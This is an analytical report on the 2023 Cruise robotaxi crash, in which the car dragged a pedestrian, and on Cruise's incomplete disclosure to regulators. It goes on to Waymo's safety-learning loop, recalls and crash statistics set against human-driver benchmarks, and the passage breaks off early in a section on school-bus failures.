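At 9:29 pm on 2 October, a Cruise robotaxi without passengers was crossing Market Street at Fifth Street, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. Both had just set off from a red light. On the far side of the intersection, a pedestrian had stepped into the crosswalk against the signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane but stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

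The table combines data from Exponent and Koopman. It counts seconds from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | about 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
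| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi's front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for the last time | 0 |

The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi came to rest with a tyre on the woman, who was critically injured, and firefighters had to lift the car to free her.

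### Why the car pulled over

Cruise's cars were designed to make an emergency stop and stay in place after a severe collision, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a less severe one to avoid blocking traffic. Exponent attributed the wrong response to errors in locating the woman and the car.

The software had tracked the woman correctly for more than half a minute, starting well before she stepped into the road. After the Nissan hit her and she tumbled over its hood and roof, the software identified her only intermittently. Its last correct identification came 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. The robotaxi braked because its sensors detected something ahead, not because the software had identified a person.

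The software then misidentified which part of the car had hit her. It located collisions from the positions it had calculated for nearby objects just before impact. By then the lidar sensors could detect little of the woman except one raised leg, bent toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision, although the front bumper had hit her. Because it treated side collisions as less severe, it had the car pull over.

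The car might still have stayed put, because it was already in the outermost lane. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop.

Exponent concluded that the root cause of the dragging was the software mistaking the collision for a side impact, and that the map error contributed. It did not blame the software's failure to reliably identify the woman as a person, because after a collision the software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person. The dragging happened because the software had her position wrong, so better pedestrian recognition would have prevented it only if it also improved the tracking.

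The car could have dragged her much further, because its programming allowed it to go up to 100 feet, or a full block, in search of a place to stop. It stopped after 20 feet because its left rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a loss of driving ability. The software never identified that a person was under the car, even though a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

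Koopman suggests that public criticism may have encouraged Cruise to have its cars move so soon after a collision. The press had covered several incidents of stranded Cruise cars blocking traffic, and a car that clears the road by itself solves that problem. This is conjecture, but it shows how fixing a frequent, mostly harmless failure can make a rare one much worse.

### What a human driver might have done

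Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. Drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking to a stop from the robotaxi's speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. A driver who started to react when the Nissan hit her would therefore have needed at least 3.1 seconds to stop but would have had only 2.9.

Exponent calculated that the Cruise robotaxi would have avoided the pedestrian completely if it had started braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. It started about half a second too late. Koopman concludes that the car could have stopped in time, but only by responding to her immediately.

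Exponent also wrote that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. That is hard to reconcile with its own calculation of the robotaxi's last chance to brake, which came more than two seconds after the Nissan hit her.

Koopman also criticises how the robotaxi drove before the crash. While the woman was in its lane, it more than doubled its speed because the software predicted she would be out of the way in time. The prediction was correct, but Koopman argues that accelerating toward someone in a crosswalk may break California law, which requires drivers to take due care and slow down as necessary. A slower car would also have had more time to stop when she landed in front of it.

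Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car's software had predicted paths for both that were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either path would cross the Cruise car's own.

Exponent wrote that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation", and Koopman agrees. The robotaxi was stationary for about a twentieth of a second. Remote assistance staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that cars wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, even if they block traffic. He adds that a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging.

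Cruise's robotaxi may therefore have done about as well as a person in the part of the crash that required fast reactions, but it did much worse once it had to determine what had just happened.

### What staff knew by the next morning

Some of Cruise's contractors saw signs of the dragging that night. According to notes from later interviews, one remote operator saw the woman "flung onto hood" and heard bumps, and another saw that the car was already pulling over. At the scene, a contractor found blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the car and photographed the trail.

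This information was slow to reach managers. Cruise did not interview the remote operators until 10 October at the earliest. The contractor said he had to bring his phone to a Cruise building instead of posting the pictures in the usual online channel, and he thought this was to protect the woman's privacy. Cruise first rated the crash as minor and took about two hours to give it the highest severity rating. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise did.

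Managers were mostly occupied with the press that night, and one executive wrote that the company was "under siege". Early news reports blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, as did a statement from the fire department. Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman but ended before the robotaxi pulled over. More than 200 employees passed through an online "war room", where the discussion turned almost entirely to correcting the news reports.

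A longer, 45-second video from nine cameras showed the dragging. It was available at 2:14 am, but Cruise's system did not alert anyone until it had finished processing the rest of the car's data at 6:28 am. By then an engineer, Matthew Wood, had worked out from remote assistance data that the car had moved with the woman underneath. He posted this at 3:45 am in a channel with 77 employees. More than 100 people attended a crisis meeting at 6:00 am where the dragging was discussed, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45 am.

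### What reporters and regulators learned

Cruise had been telling reporters that its car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". By the morning, senior leaders knew this was false but decided not to correct it. One participant recalled someone arguing that changing the statement would damage Cruise's credibility, and the head of communications wanted to avoid another round of news coverage. Staff kept giving reporters the same statement into the afternoon, along with a video that ended when the car hit the woman.

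Cruise staff planned instead to play the full video for officials and wait for questions, reasoning that "the video speaks for itself". The table shows Quinn Emanuel's account of what happened on 3 October.

| Officials | What happened on 3 October | When Cruise sent the full video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NHTSA | The video kept cutting out, and nobody mentioned the dragging | The same day |
| DMV | Cruise and the DMV disagree about which footage Cruise showed; nobody mentioned the dragging | 13 October |
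| Public Utilities Commission | Cruise described the crash by phone without the dragging; the two sides disagree about whether it offered to show the video | 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The video played properly, officials asked about the car's second movement, and Cruise confirmed it | Not needed, since they had watched it |

Cruise also played the video to an adviser in the mayor's office that morning, again with connection problems and without mentioning the dragging.

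Cruise's staff had expected NHTSA to ask about the dragging. In a meeting just before the call with the agency, a company lawyer called it the "Biggest issue candidly", and Wood had an answer ready. But when the video failed, nobody told NHTSA what it had missed. Wood reportedly remarked on the call that the last thing anyone would want to do was move the car with a pedestrian underneath. He was probably explaining why the car had stayed in place for the rescue, but some colleagues later worried that NHTSA might have taken him to mean that the car had never moved with her underneath.

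The written reports are harder to excuse, because a poor connection cannot explain what they left out. NHTSA's Standing General Order asks for a description of events before, during and after a crash. Cruise filed its one-day report on 3 October, after sending NHTSA the full video. NHTSA found that the report omitted the dragging. The paralegal who drafted it said he did not know about the dragging. Koopman points out that a senior lawyer and the communications director both approved the report, although a few hours earlier the lawyer had called the dragging the biggest issue. In its ten-day report, Cruise wrote that it had no updates. It added the dragging on 3 November, after General Motors urged it to give a full account.

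The public first learned of the dragging on 6 October, when Forbes quoted a local politician, Aaron Peskin. Cruise had declined to answer the magazine's questions about it.

### The dispute with the DMV

The DMV maintains that the footage it saw on 3 October ended when the robotaxi first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging only from another government agency. Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting say Wood played the full video, with interruptions, but one shares the DMV's recollection. An examination of Wood's computer could not determine which account is correct.

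The DMV's reaction to a later video supports Cruise. On 13 October, Cruise showed the department a different compilation, which left out the camera angles that showed the impact and the pull-over most clearly. A DMV official reportedly objected that this was not the video the department had seen and asked for the nine-camera version. The department had therefore probably seen at least part of the full video, though it could still have missed the dragging because the connection failed or because some officials had looked away in shock.

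Quinn Emanuel concluded that Wood had probably played or tried to play the full video, but considered the question "beside the point" because Cruise should have told the DMV about the dragging in words. A California Highway Patrol official made the same complaint to Cruise on 16 October, saying the company had an "affirmative duty" to volunteer such facts.

Poor coordination explains some of this. Different employees attended each meeting, and several had not watched the full video beforehand. Cruise's chief legal officer said he went into and came out of the DMV meeting without knowing about the dragging. But the company could have corrected this that afternoon, when city officials watched the video without interruption and immediately asked about the car's movement. Two Cruise employees seeing the video for the first time also noticed it at once. Nobody discussed it with the colleagues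 who had met NHTSA and the DMV, or called either agency to explain.

### The decision to keep driving

At 12:40 pm on 3 October, engineers presented their analysis to senior leaders and asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a quick fix. Kyle Vogt, by then chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided to keep the cars driving. They thought the fleet's overall safety record did not justify a shutdown, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case".

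He may have been right about the odds. Cruise later estimated that a similar collision would occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If the fleet drove another million miles in the three weeks before California suspended it, the chance of a repeat would have been about 1% to 10%.

However, Vogt and West made the decision about 15 hours after the crash, before Cruise had a fix. The overall record was also weak evidence about this danger, because a fleet can have few collisions and still respond badly to one of them. Koopman argues that a temporary halt would have given Cruise more credibility with regulators. It would also have protected the company from the consequences of a second such crash, which would have been far worse than losing a few weeks of driving.

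### The report's verdict on motive

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. In its view, a company that wanted to hide the dragging would not have sent NHTSA the full video the same day or played it repeatedly to city officials.

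Other evidence is less favourable to Cruise. Witnesses reported that senior employees were relieved the DMV had missed the dragging, and one recalled a remark to the effect that "we dodged a bullet". Relief afterwards does not prove a plan to deceive, as Quinn Emanuel reasoned, but employees who realised that a regulator had misunderstood the crash still had a duty to correct the mistake. Cruise also knowingly kept giving the press a false account.

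Quinn Emanuel conducted the investigation for its clients, Cruise and General Motors, and did not interview the regulators. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

Cruise's later admission to federal prosecutors goes further than the earlier report. In November 2024, the company admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The admission concerned Cruise's written reporting to NHTSA, so it does not establish what happened in the meeting with the DMV.

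### The suspension and the recall

On 24 October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. It said that the cars might not respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians and that Cruise had failed to disclose the pull-over manoeuvre. The omission, it wrote, hindered the department's ability to judge whether the cars were safe. On this view, disclosure is part of operating safely, because a regulator that doesn't know about a failure cannot check whether the company has corrected it.

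Cruise told NHTSA on 27 October that it was pausing driverless operations everywhere. It then recalled the collision-detection software in 950 vehicles, all of which it believed had the defect, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). The update changed how the software responds after a collision, and Cruise stated that an updated car would have remained stationary after the 2 October collision. Cruise had already sent the update to test cars with safety drivers. It promised to update the driverless fleet before returning it to service, Fortune (2023) reported.

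The recall dealt with the cars pulling over after a collision, and fixing that would not change how they approached pedestrians. According to NHTSA, it had already opened an investigation on 16 October into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians, after two reported crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

Cruise estimated that such a collision "could have recurred every 10 million to 100 million miles", according to a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. At that rate, a fault of this kind would cause about 3 to 27 serious collisions over Waymo's 271 million driverless miles, which shows why rare faults matter to a growing fleet.

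Cruise encountered the fault early in its fleet's driving. The company said that its cars had driven just over five million miles in total by October 2023. If the fault caused a collision once in 10 million miles on average, the chance of at least one over that distance was about 39%. If it caused one in 100 million miles, the chance was only about 5%.

The early crash is still consistent with the estimate, because the software may have had other faults that were just as rare, as in Koopman's heavy-tail argument. If 20 faults each caused a collision once in 100 million miles, a fleet would have, on average, about one collision in its first five million miles.

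### Penalties and closure

Vogt resigned in November 2023, and the company's chief product officer and head of communications also left. Nine more people, including leaders from the legal, government affairs and safety teams, left in December, according to Cruise. On 14 December the company announced it was laying off 24% of its workforce.

The official penalties took longer:

| Date | Authority | Penalty |
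| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| 30 September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 |

Cruise had offered the Public Utilities Commission $75,000 in January 2024. Chapman (2024), in *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*, explains that Cruise settled with NHTSA for failing to report the crash fully. The settlement also required Cruise to submit regular reports on its operations and meet the agency every quarter, according to Insurance Journal's *Cruise Gets More Oversight After California Robotaxi Dragging Incident* (2024).

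The three penalties came to about $2.1 million. Cruise lost more than $700 million in the third quarter of 2023 (Insurance Journal, 2023), so the penalties equalled less than seven hours of its losses. Losing the permits was much more serious because General Motors' revenue forecast for Cruise depended on expanding the service quickly. In June 2023, General Motors' chief executive, Mary Barra, had repeated the forecast that Cruise could bring in $50 billion in revenue by 2030.

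In December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis and move the technical work into driver assistance. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. Cruise was already losing a lot of money before the October 2023 crash, and General Motors kept funding it for more than a year afterwards, so the crash was not the only reason. But the suspension left Cruise with large costs and no driverless service in its main market while Waymo continued to expand.

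Cruise's engineers had therefore learned how to prevent the dragging, but the company never used the fix in a driverless service. RAND's case for early release depends on cars staying on the road long enough for such fixes to save lives. The backlash mostly hurt Cruise and did not halt the whole industry, which Kalra had feared a backlash might do. Cruise's poor disclosure probably contributed as much to the damage as the crash did.

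Other companies can still learn from the crash, largely because the scandal forced Cruise to disclose so much. Cruise waived legal privilege to publish Quinn Emanuel's report, with Exponent's analysis attached. Koopman used them to write recommendations for operators of driverless cars. One is that after a collision a car should not move until its software has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone who may be underneath. But Cruise withheld much of Exponent's technical analysis as confidential, so engineers elsewhere know what the software got wrong but less about how its tracking failed.

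## Waymo: the learning loop and the crash record

Unlike Cruise, Waymo has kept a driverless service running long enough to correct its cars and see the effect. By Waymo's own count, the fleet had 82% fewer injury crashes up to June 2026 than human drivers would have had over the same distance. But Waymo's researchers had already found a reduction of about 80% over the first 7 million miles. The record is therefore good evidence that the cars drive more safely than people, but much weaker evidence that they became safer through use.

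### From bad driving to training data

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes the company's learning loop, which uses three AI models called the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic:

1. The Critic searches records of the fleet's driving for anything unsafe, illegal or uncomfortable, such as harsh braking.
2. Waymo generates a better way of handling each situation and adds it to the training data.
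3. Engineers retrain the Driver.
4. They test the new version in the Simulator, and the Critic checks whether the driving has improved.
5. Once the new version passes a safety review, Waymo sends it to the cars.

Step 2 is necessary because a robotaxi, unlike a customer's Tesla, has no driver whose behaviour the software can copy. Waymo used to train mainly on human driving, but its driverless miles now far outnumber its manual ones.

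The Critic also lets Waymo find problems without waiting for a crash or a complaint. Waymo says it examines the millions of miles the fleet drives each week and tens of billions more in simulation, and that it also receives reports from riders and local communities. A second loop runs entirely in simulation and uses reinforcement learning, in which the Driver practises and receives rewards or penalties for its actions.

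Waymo argues that without a good Critic, the Driver would risk "grading its own homework". But the Critic is not fully independent, because Waymo builds the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic from the same Waymo Foundation Model. If that model misinterprets a scene, the Driver may handle it badly, the Simulator may reproduce it wrongly and the Critic may not detect the error. Reports from people outside the company are valuable partly because they don't depend on that model.

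### Checks in the car and before release

The Driver combines a fast part, which merges camera, lidar and radar data, with a slower vision-language model for unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire beside a clear lane, for example, the slower model can prompt the car to take another route. Waymo says this model also helps when an officer is directing traffic by hand, but one of the company's cars misread such a scene in the autumn of 2026.

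Waymo's separate safety layer checks the Driver's planned paths against physical limits and traffic laws and can reject them. It resembles the simpler safety system that researchers proposed in 2019. They wanted engineers to be able to verify that system by conventional means, but Waymo's layer is partly built on AI. Unless the layer uses different sensor data, it would also be little help if the car failed to detect an obstacle.

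Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before safety-relevant software updates, new service areas and new vehicle models. The criteria cover how well the software performs where it will drive, whether Waymo has reduced the known risks, and whether its monitoring can catch new ones. A steering committee and a safety board help judge whether the remaining risk meets targets Waymo chose in advance. The announcement doesn't give those targets, so readers can't tell how strict they are.

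Waymo uses crash data at the end of this process, to check whether its predictions were right. The company intends its cars to be acceptably safe before release and to improve afterwards, which is more cautious than relying on public driving to make them safe.

### Three early recalls

In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and stuck out at an angle across two lanes. A Waymo robotaxi mispredicted how the pickup would move and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Neither collision injured anyone.

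Waymo began sending out a correction nine days later and finished on 12 January 2024. In February it filed a software recall covering 444 cars. This pass through the learning loop took about a month and applied one correction to the whole fleet. The first collision did not help the second robotaxi avoid its own minutes later, because Waymo's engineers had not yet found the cause.

The next recall followed a crash in May 2024, when an empty robotaxi pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a utility pole. The software had underestimated the damage from hitting the pole, and the map did not mark a hard edge between the pole and the roadway. Waymo corrected both and recalled 672 cars in June.

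A third problem took much longer to correct. Between 2022 and late 2024, Waymo's cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers 16 times, without causing injuries. The company released a fix in November 2024 and filed a recall covering 1,212 cars in May 2025, a year after NHTSA began investigating. Chains and gates are thin and often cross places where a car could otherwise drive, so several faults may have contributed. Even so, 16 collisions is far from the ideal of removing each fault after its first failure.

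### The crash record to June 2026

Waymo compares its driverless cars' crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles. It counts crashes regardless of fault. Some of the counts in the table are calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers (estimated) | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
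| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |

Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Nearly half of the difference comes from vehicle-to-vehicle collisions at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had an estimated 404. Waymo's advantage is smaller in rear-end crashes, with 88 against an estimated 169. These make up almost half of its injury crashes, and in most rear-end crashes the robotaxi is the car in front.

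### How Waymo estimates the human crash rate

To estimate how often human drivers crash, Waymo starts with police records from the counties where it operates. It counts the passenger vehicles in crashes on surface streets and divides by the total miles passenger vehicles drove on those streets. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes instead would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

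Waymo next raises the human figure for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of such crashes are never reported to the police. It does not make this adjustment for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

The last step adjusts for where the cars drive. Suppose people have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If they do a fifth of their driving downtown, their average is 2.8. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, it should be compared with a human rate of 4.8. Waymo does this calculation using map squares of about half a square mile. When it introduced the method in October 2024, the human injury rate used for comparison rose by 29%, according to release notes from Waymo (2025).

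These two adjustments make Waymo look better, but they account for only part of its lead. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's reduction falls from 82% to 74%. Leaving out the adjustment for location as well gives a reduction of about 66%, if that adjustment still has about the effect it had in 2024.

The benchmark covers only surface streets, so it cannot show how safely the cars drive on freeways. It also doesn't adjust for time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison would be unfair to Waymo if its cars drive an unusual amount at night.

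A more serious complication is that a robotaxi on its way to a passenger has no one inside who could get hurt, while a human-driven car always does. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that among several companies' more serious driverless crashes, 44% of those with someone aboard the robotaxi caused an injury, compared with 28% overall. If Waymo's injury rate rose in the same proportion, its reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 72%. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in crashes with an airbag deployment is also 82%.

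### The insurers' studies

IIHS used a different method to reach its figure of 68% fewer crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. This let them compare Waymo directly with police records, without estimating how many human crashes go unreported. Up to the end of 2024, they counted 64 such Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

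Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. It had slightly more in Austin, but that result is based on only two Waymo crashes. The San Francisco figure is based on 25 crashes, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 58%.

Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in the San Francisco area. IIHS's 35% reduction includes crashes without injuries, which explains part of the gap. For injury crashes alone, IIHS's figures give a reduction of about 76%, based on roughly five crashes. The two also use different benchmarks for human drivers, 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.27 for IIHS. Waymo's benchmark adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive, while IIHS's uses police reports from the whole urban area.

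Each method has a weakness. IIHS compares robotaxis on busy streets with people who drive partly in quieter suburbs, which probably understates Waymo's advantage. Waymo applies a national estimate of unreported crashes to cities where the real share may differ. Waymo also says California's police records miss many crashes without injuries, and in June 2025 it removed police-reported crashes from its main results page, though the figures remain in its downloads.

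The IIHS study is not completely independent of Waymo. Teoh and Kidd had earlier worked with Waymo researchers on guidelines for such comparisons, and they read crash descriptions that robotaxi companies had written. Those descriptions can mislead. When Jang had a language model read them, it recognised only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the point of contact suggested that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. Human readers may do better, but they have to work from the same descriptions.

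Insurance claims are a third measure. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of claims that other people made against Waymo's cars. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. Over 25 million miles, it had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Such claims usually depend on who was responsible, so they are a better measure of how often Waymo causes harm than a count of all crashes.

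In the second Swiss Re study, Waymo also had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021. This result addresses a common criticism, raised in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), that Waymo might look less impressive next to new cars with modern safety features.

### What the averages leave out

The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The comparison therefore shows what happens when robotaxis replace today's drivers, and a careful, sober driver would be harder to beat. Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than human drivers have does not by itself make a robotaxi "safe". Waymo uses an attentive, unimpaired driver as a standard in simulations, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

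Crash statistics also omit some problems robotaxis cause. NBC Bay Area reported accusations that Waymo's cars had blocked emergency crews and nearly hit school crossing guards. In March 2026, a Waymo delayed an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026), an unofficial copy of a Verge report. Such a delay could cause a death that crash statistics wouldn't include.

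Teoh and colleagues point out that extra traffic could also offset some of the benefit. But at Waymo's current injury rate, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for each human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

### Deaths, and a child in Santa Monica

Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too low for a meaningful comparison. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in any company's reports from 2021 to 2024, but this is weak evidence that Waymo has a lower fatal-crash rate than human drivers. At the human rate in their data, about 2.2 fatal-crash involvements per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had a one in three chance of avoiding a fatal crash over Waymo's 50 million miles.

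Waymo's cars were in at least two fatal crashes in 2025. In San Francisco, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in another vehicle. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then hit and killed him. Waymo's cars do not appear to have caused either death.

By June 2026, Waymo had counted about three crashes with a death or serious injury, excluding crashes for which it had not yet obtained a police report. At most three of these can have been fatal. At the human rate, the fleet would have been in about six fatal crashes, but it would still have had three or fewer about 15% of the time by chance. We therefore cannot yet conclude from this record that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers.

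Waymo has also tried to estimate its effect on deaths through simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. Much of the first result is to be expected, because a system designed not to speed or drive distracted would avoid many of these crashes by driving normally.

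On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Both NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the car had less than a fifth of the kinetic energy at impact that it would have had at 14 mph.

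But Waymo's comparison is about how quickly the car reacted once it could detect the child. A careful driver might already have been going slower than 17 mph, with children nearby and parked cars blocking the view. NHTSA is examining whether the robotaxi was cautious enough for the conditions. Koopman made a similar criticism of Cruise's car in the 2023 crash.

### Did the cars become safer with use?

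If fleet learning made a large difference after release, Waymo's later miles should be safer than its earlier ones. The company's total doesn't show whether they are, because it combines all driverless miles since 2020. But we can calculate a crash rate for each period by comparing the totals Waymo published at different dates.

The first figure comes from *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), and the others come from successive versions of Waymo's results page. The 95% intervals give the range of true rates consistent with each count, assuming that crashes happen independently (a Poisson distribution).

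| Period | Driverless miles | Injury crashes | Crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to October 2023 | 7.1 million | 3 | 0.41 | 0.09–1.23 |
| November 2023 to December 2025 | 163.6 million | 119 | 0.73 | 0.60–0.87 |
| January to March 2026 | 49.9 million | 34 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.95 |
| April to June 2026 | 50.7 million | 27 | 0.53 | 0.35–0.77 |

The first rate is based on three crashes, so its low value doesn't mean that the cars got worse. Waymo also widened its definition of an injury crash in October 2024, after two outsiders contacted the company about its data. That change and a revised report added six older crashes to the total. If two of them happened before November 2023, the first rate would be 0.70.

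The fall in 2026 looks more like learning, but Waymo was also driving in different places by then, and it added Atlanta to its totals in March. The next table leaves out Atlanta and compares the other four areas before and after the end of 2025. The counts come from Waymo's published rates, and each reduction is relative to human drivers in the same places.

| Area | Waymo's rate to December 2025 | Waymo's rate, January–June 2026 | Reduction to December 2025 | Reduction, January–June 2026 |
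| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 0.58 | 0.51 | 71% | 73% |
| San Francisco | 0.77 | 0.48 | 90% | 91% |
| Los Angeles | 0.90 | 0.82 | 64% | 67% |
| Austin | 0.65 | 0.39 | 80% | 88% |
| All four | 0.71 | 0.59 | 82% | 82% |

Waymo's crash rate fell in all four areas, but the human benchmark fell too, most sharply around San Francisco. This suggests Waymo's new miles there were on safer streets, although revisions to the human data could also have contributed. Compared with human drivers, Waymo improved only slightly in each area. Its reduction in crashes relative to human drivers across all four areas combined stayed at 82% because Los Angeles, where Waymo's advantage is smallest, made up a larger share of the new miles.

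Waymo had 54 injury crashes in the first half of 2026, compared with the roughly 61 it would have had if its advantage over human drivers had stayed the same in each area. A count of 61 typically varies by about 8 by chance, so the difference could easily be luck. The count of 54 could also rise, since companies sometimes add an injury to a crash report months later.

IIHS's data contain a somewhat stronger hint of learning. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, while the human rate hardly changed. Waymo's rate fell in both Phoenix and San Francisco, so the drop is not just a result of Waymo shifting its driving between cities. But there were only 16 crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, and the difference could be due to chance. The rate of injury crashes fell more steeply, from about 0.66 to 0.20 per million miles, but there were just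 14 of them in total.

Waymo says it doesn't divide its results by software release because smaller groups of miles would weaken the statistics. That is a fair point about single releases. The fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week in March 2026, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). At that rate, a release used for a month would cover about 17 million miles and have roughly 12 injury crashes, too few to compare it with the release before it.

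Waymo could still divide the record into longer periods, as the tables do, but only a large improvement would be detectable. Waymo would need roughly 70 million miles in each of two periods to have an 80% chance of detecting that the injury rate had halved. Detecting a 25% improvement would take about 330 million miles in each, more than the fleet had driven in total by June 2026. The record therefore makes a large recent improvement unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one.

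The simplest reading is that Waymo achieved most of the reduction from the start and maintained it as the service grew. Jang puts the reduction in injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles at 80%, close to the latest figure. In *Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system*, Victor, Kusano and colleagues reported no injuries in the first million miles, although human drivers would have had roughly a 5% chance of the same result. CleanTechnica reported that Waymo has also emphasised the "consistency" of its results.

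The kinds of crash Waymo avoids have also stayed similar. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, which still had one of the largest reductions at 271.3 million miles.

This favours the view that Waymo's safety came mainly from years of preparation and from limiting where the cars could drive. But that preparation included a great deal of learning on public roads, with safety drivers in the cars. Learning after release may also have helped keep Waymo's crash rate from rising when it entered new cities. The crash record cannot show what would have happened if Waymo had stopped updating its software.

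Total crashes are also a poor measure of learning because Waymo's cars cause few of them. Teoh and colleagues judged that the robotaxi was, or might have been, the main cause of only 10 of the 64 crashes they counted. Correcting every fault behind those ten would have cut Waymo's crash rate by only 16%, which would be hard to distinguish from chance. A better test of the loop is to follow one known fault and see whether it causes the same failure after Waymo has corrected that fault.

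## Waymo: failures that returned after a software fix

Two of Waymo's known problems have a public record long enough to show whether the fixes worked. Its cars drove past stopped school buses, and they drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. In each case Waymo updated the software in every affected car, but cars later repeated the error. Waymo has reported no collisions from either problem, so neither affects its low crash rate.

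### School buses: the first failures and their cause

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Other drivers must wait until the lights are off and the arm is back in. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it. The car came from a side street on the bus's right, crossed in front of the bus near students who were getting off, and drove down the bus's left side past the stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

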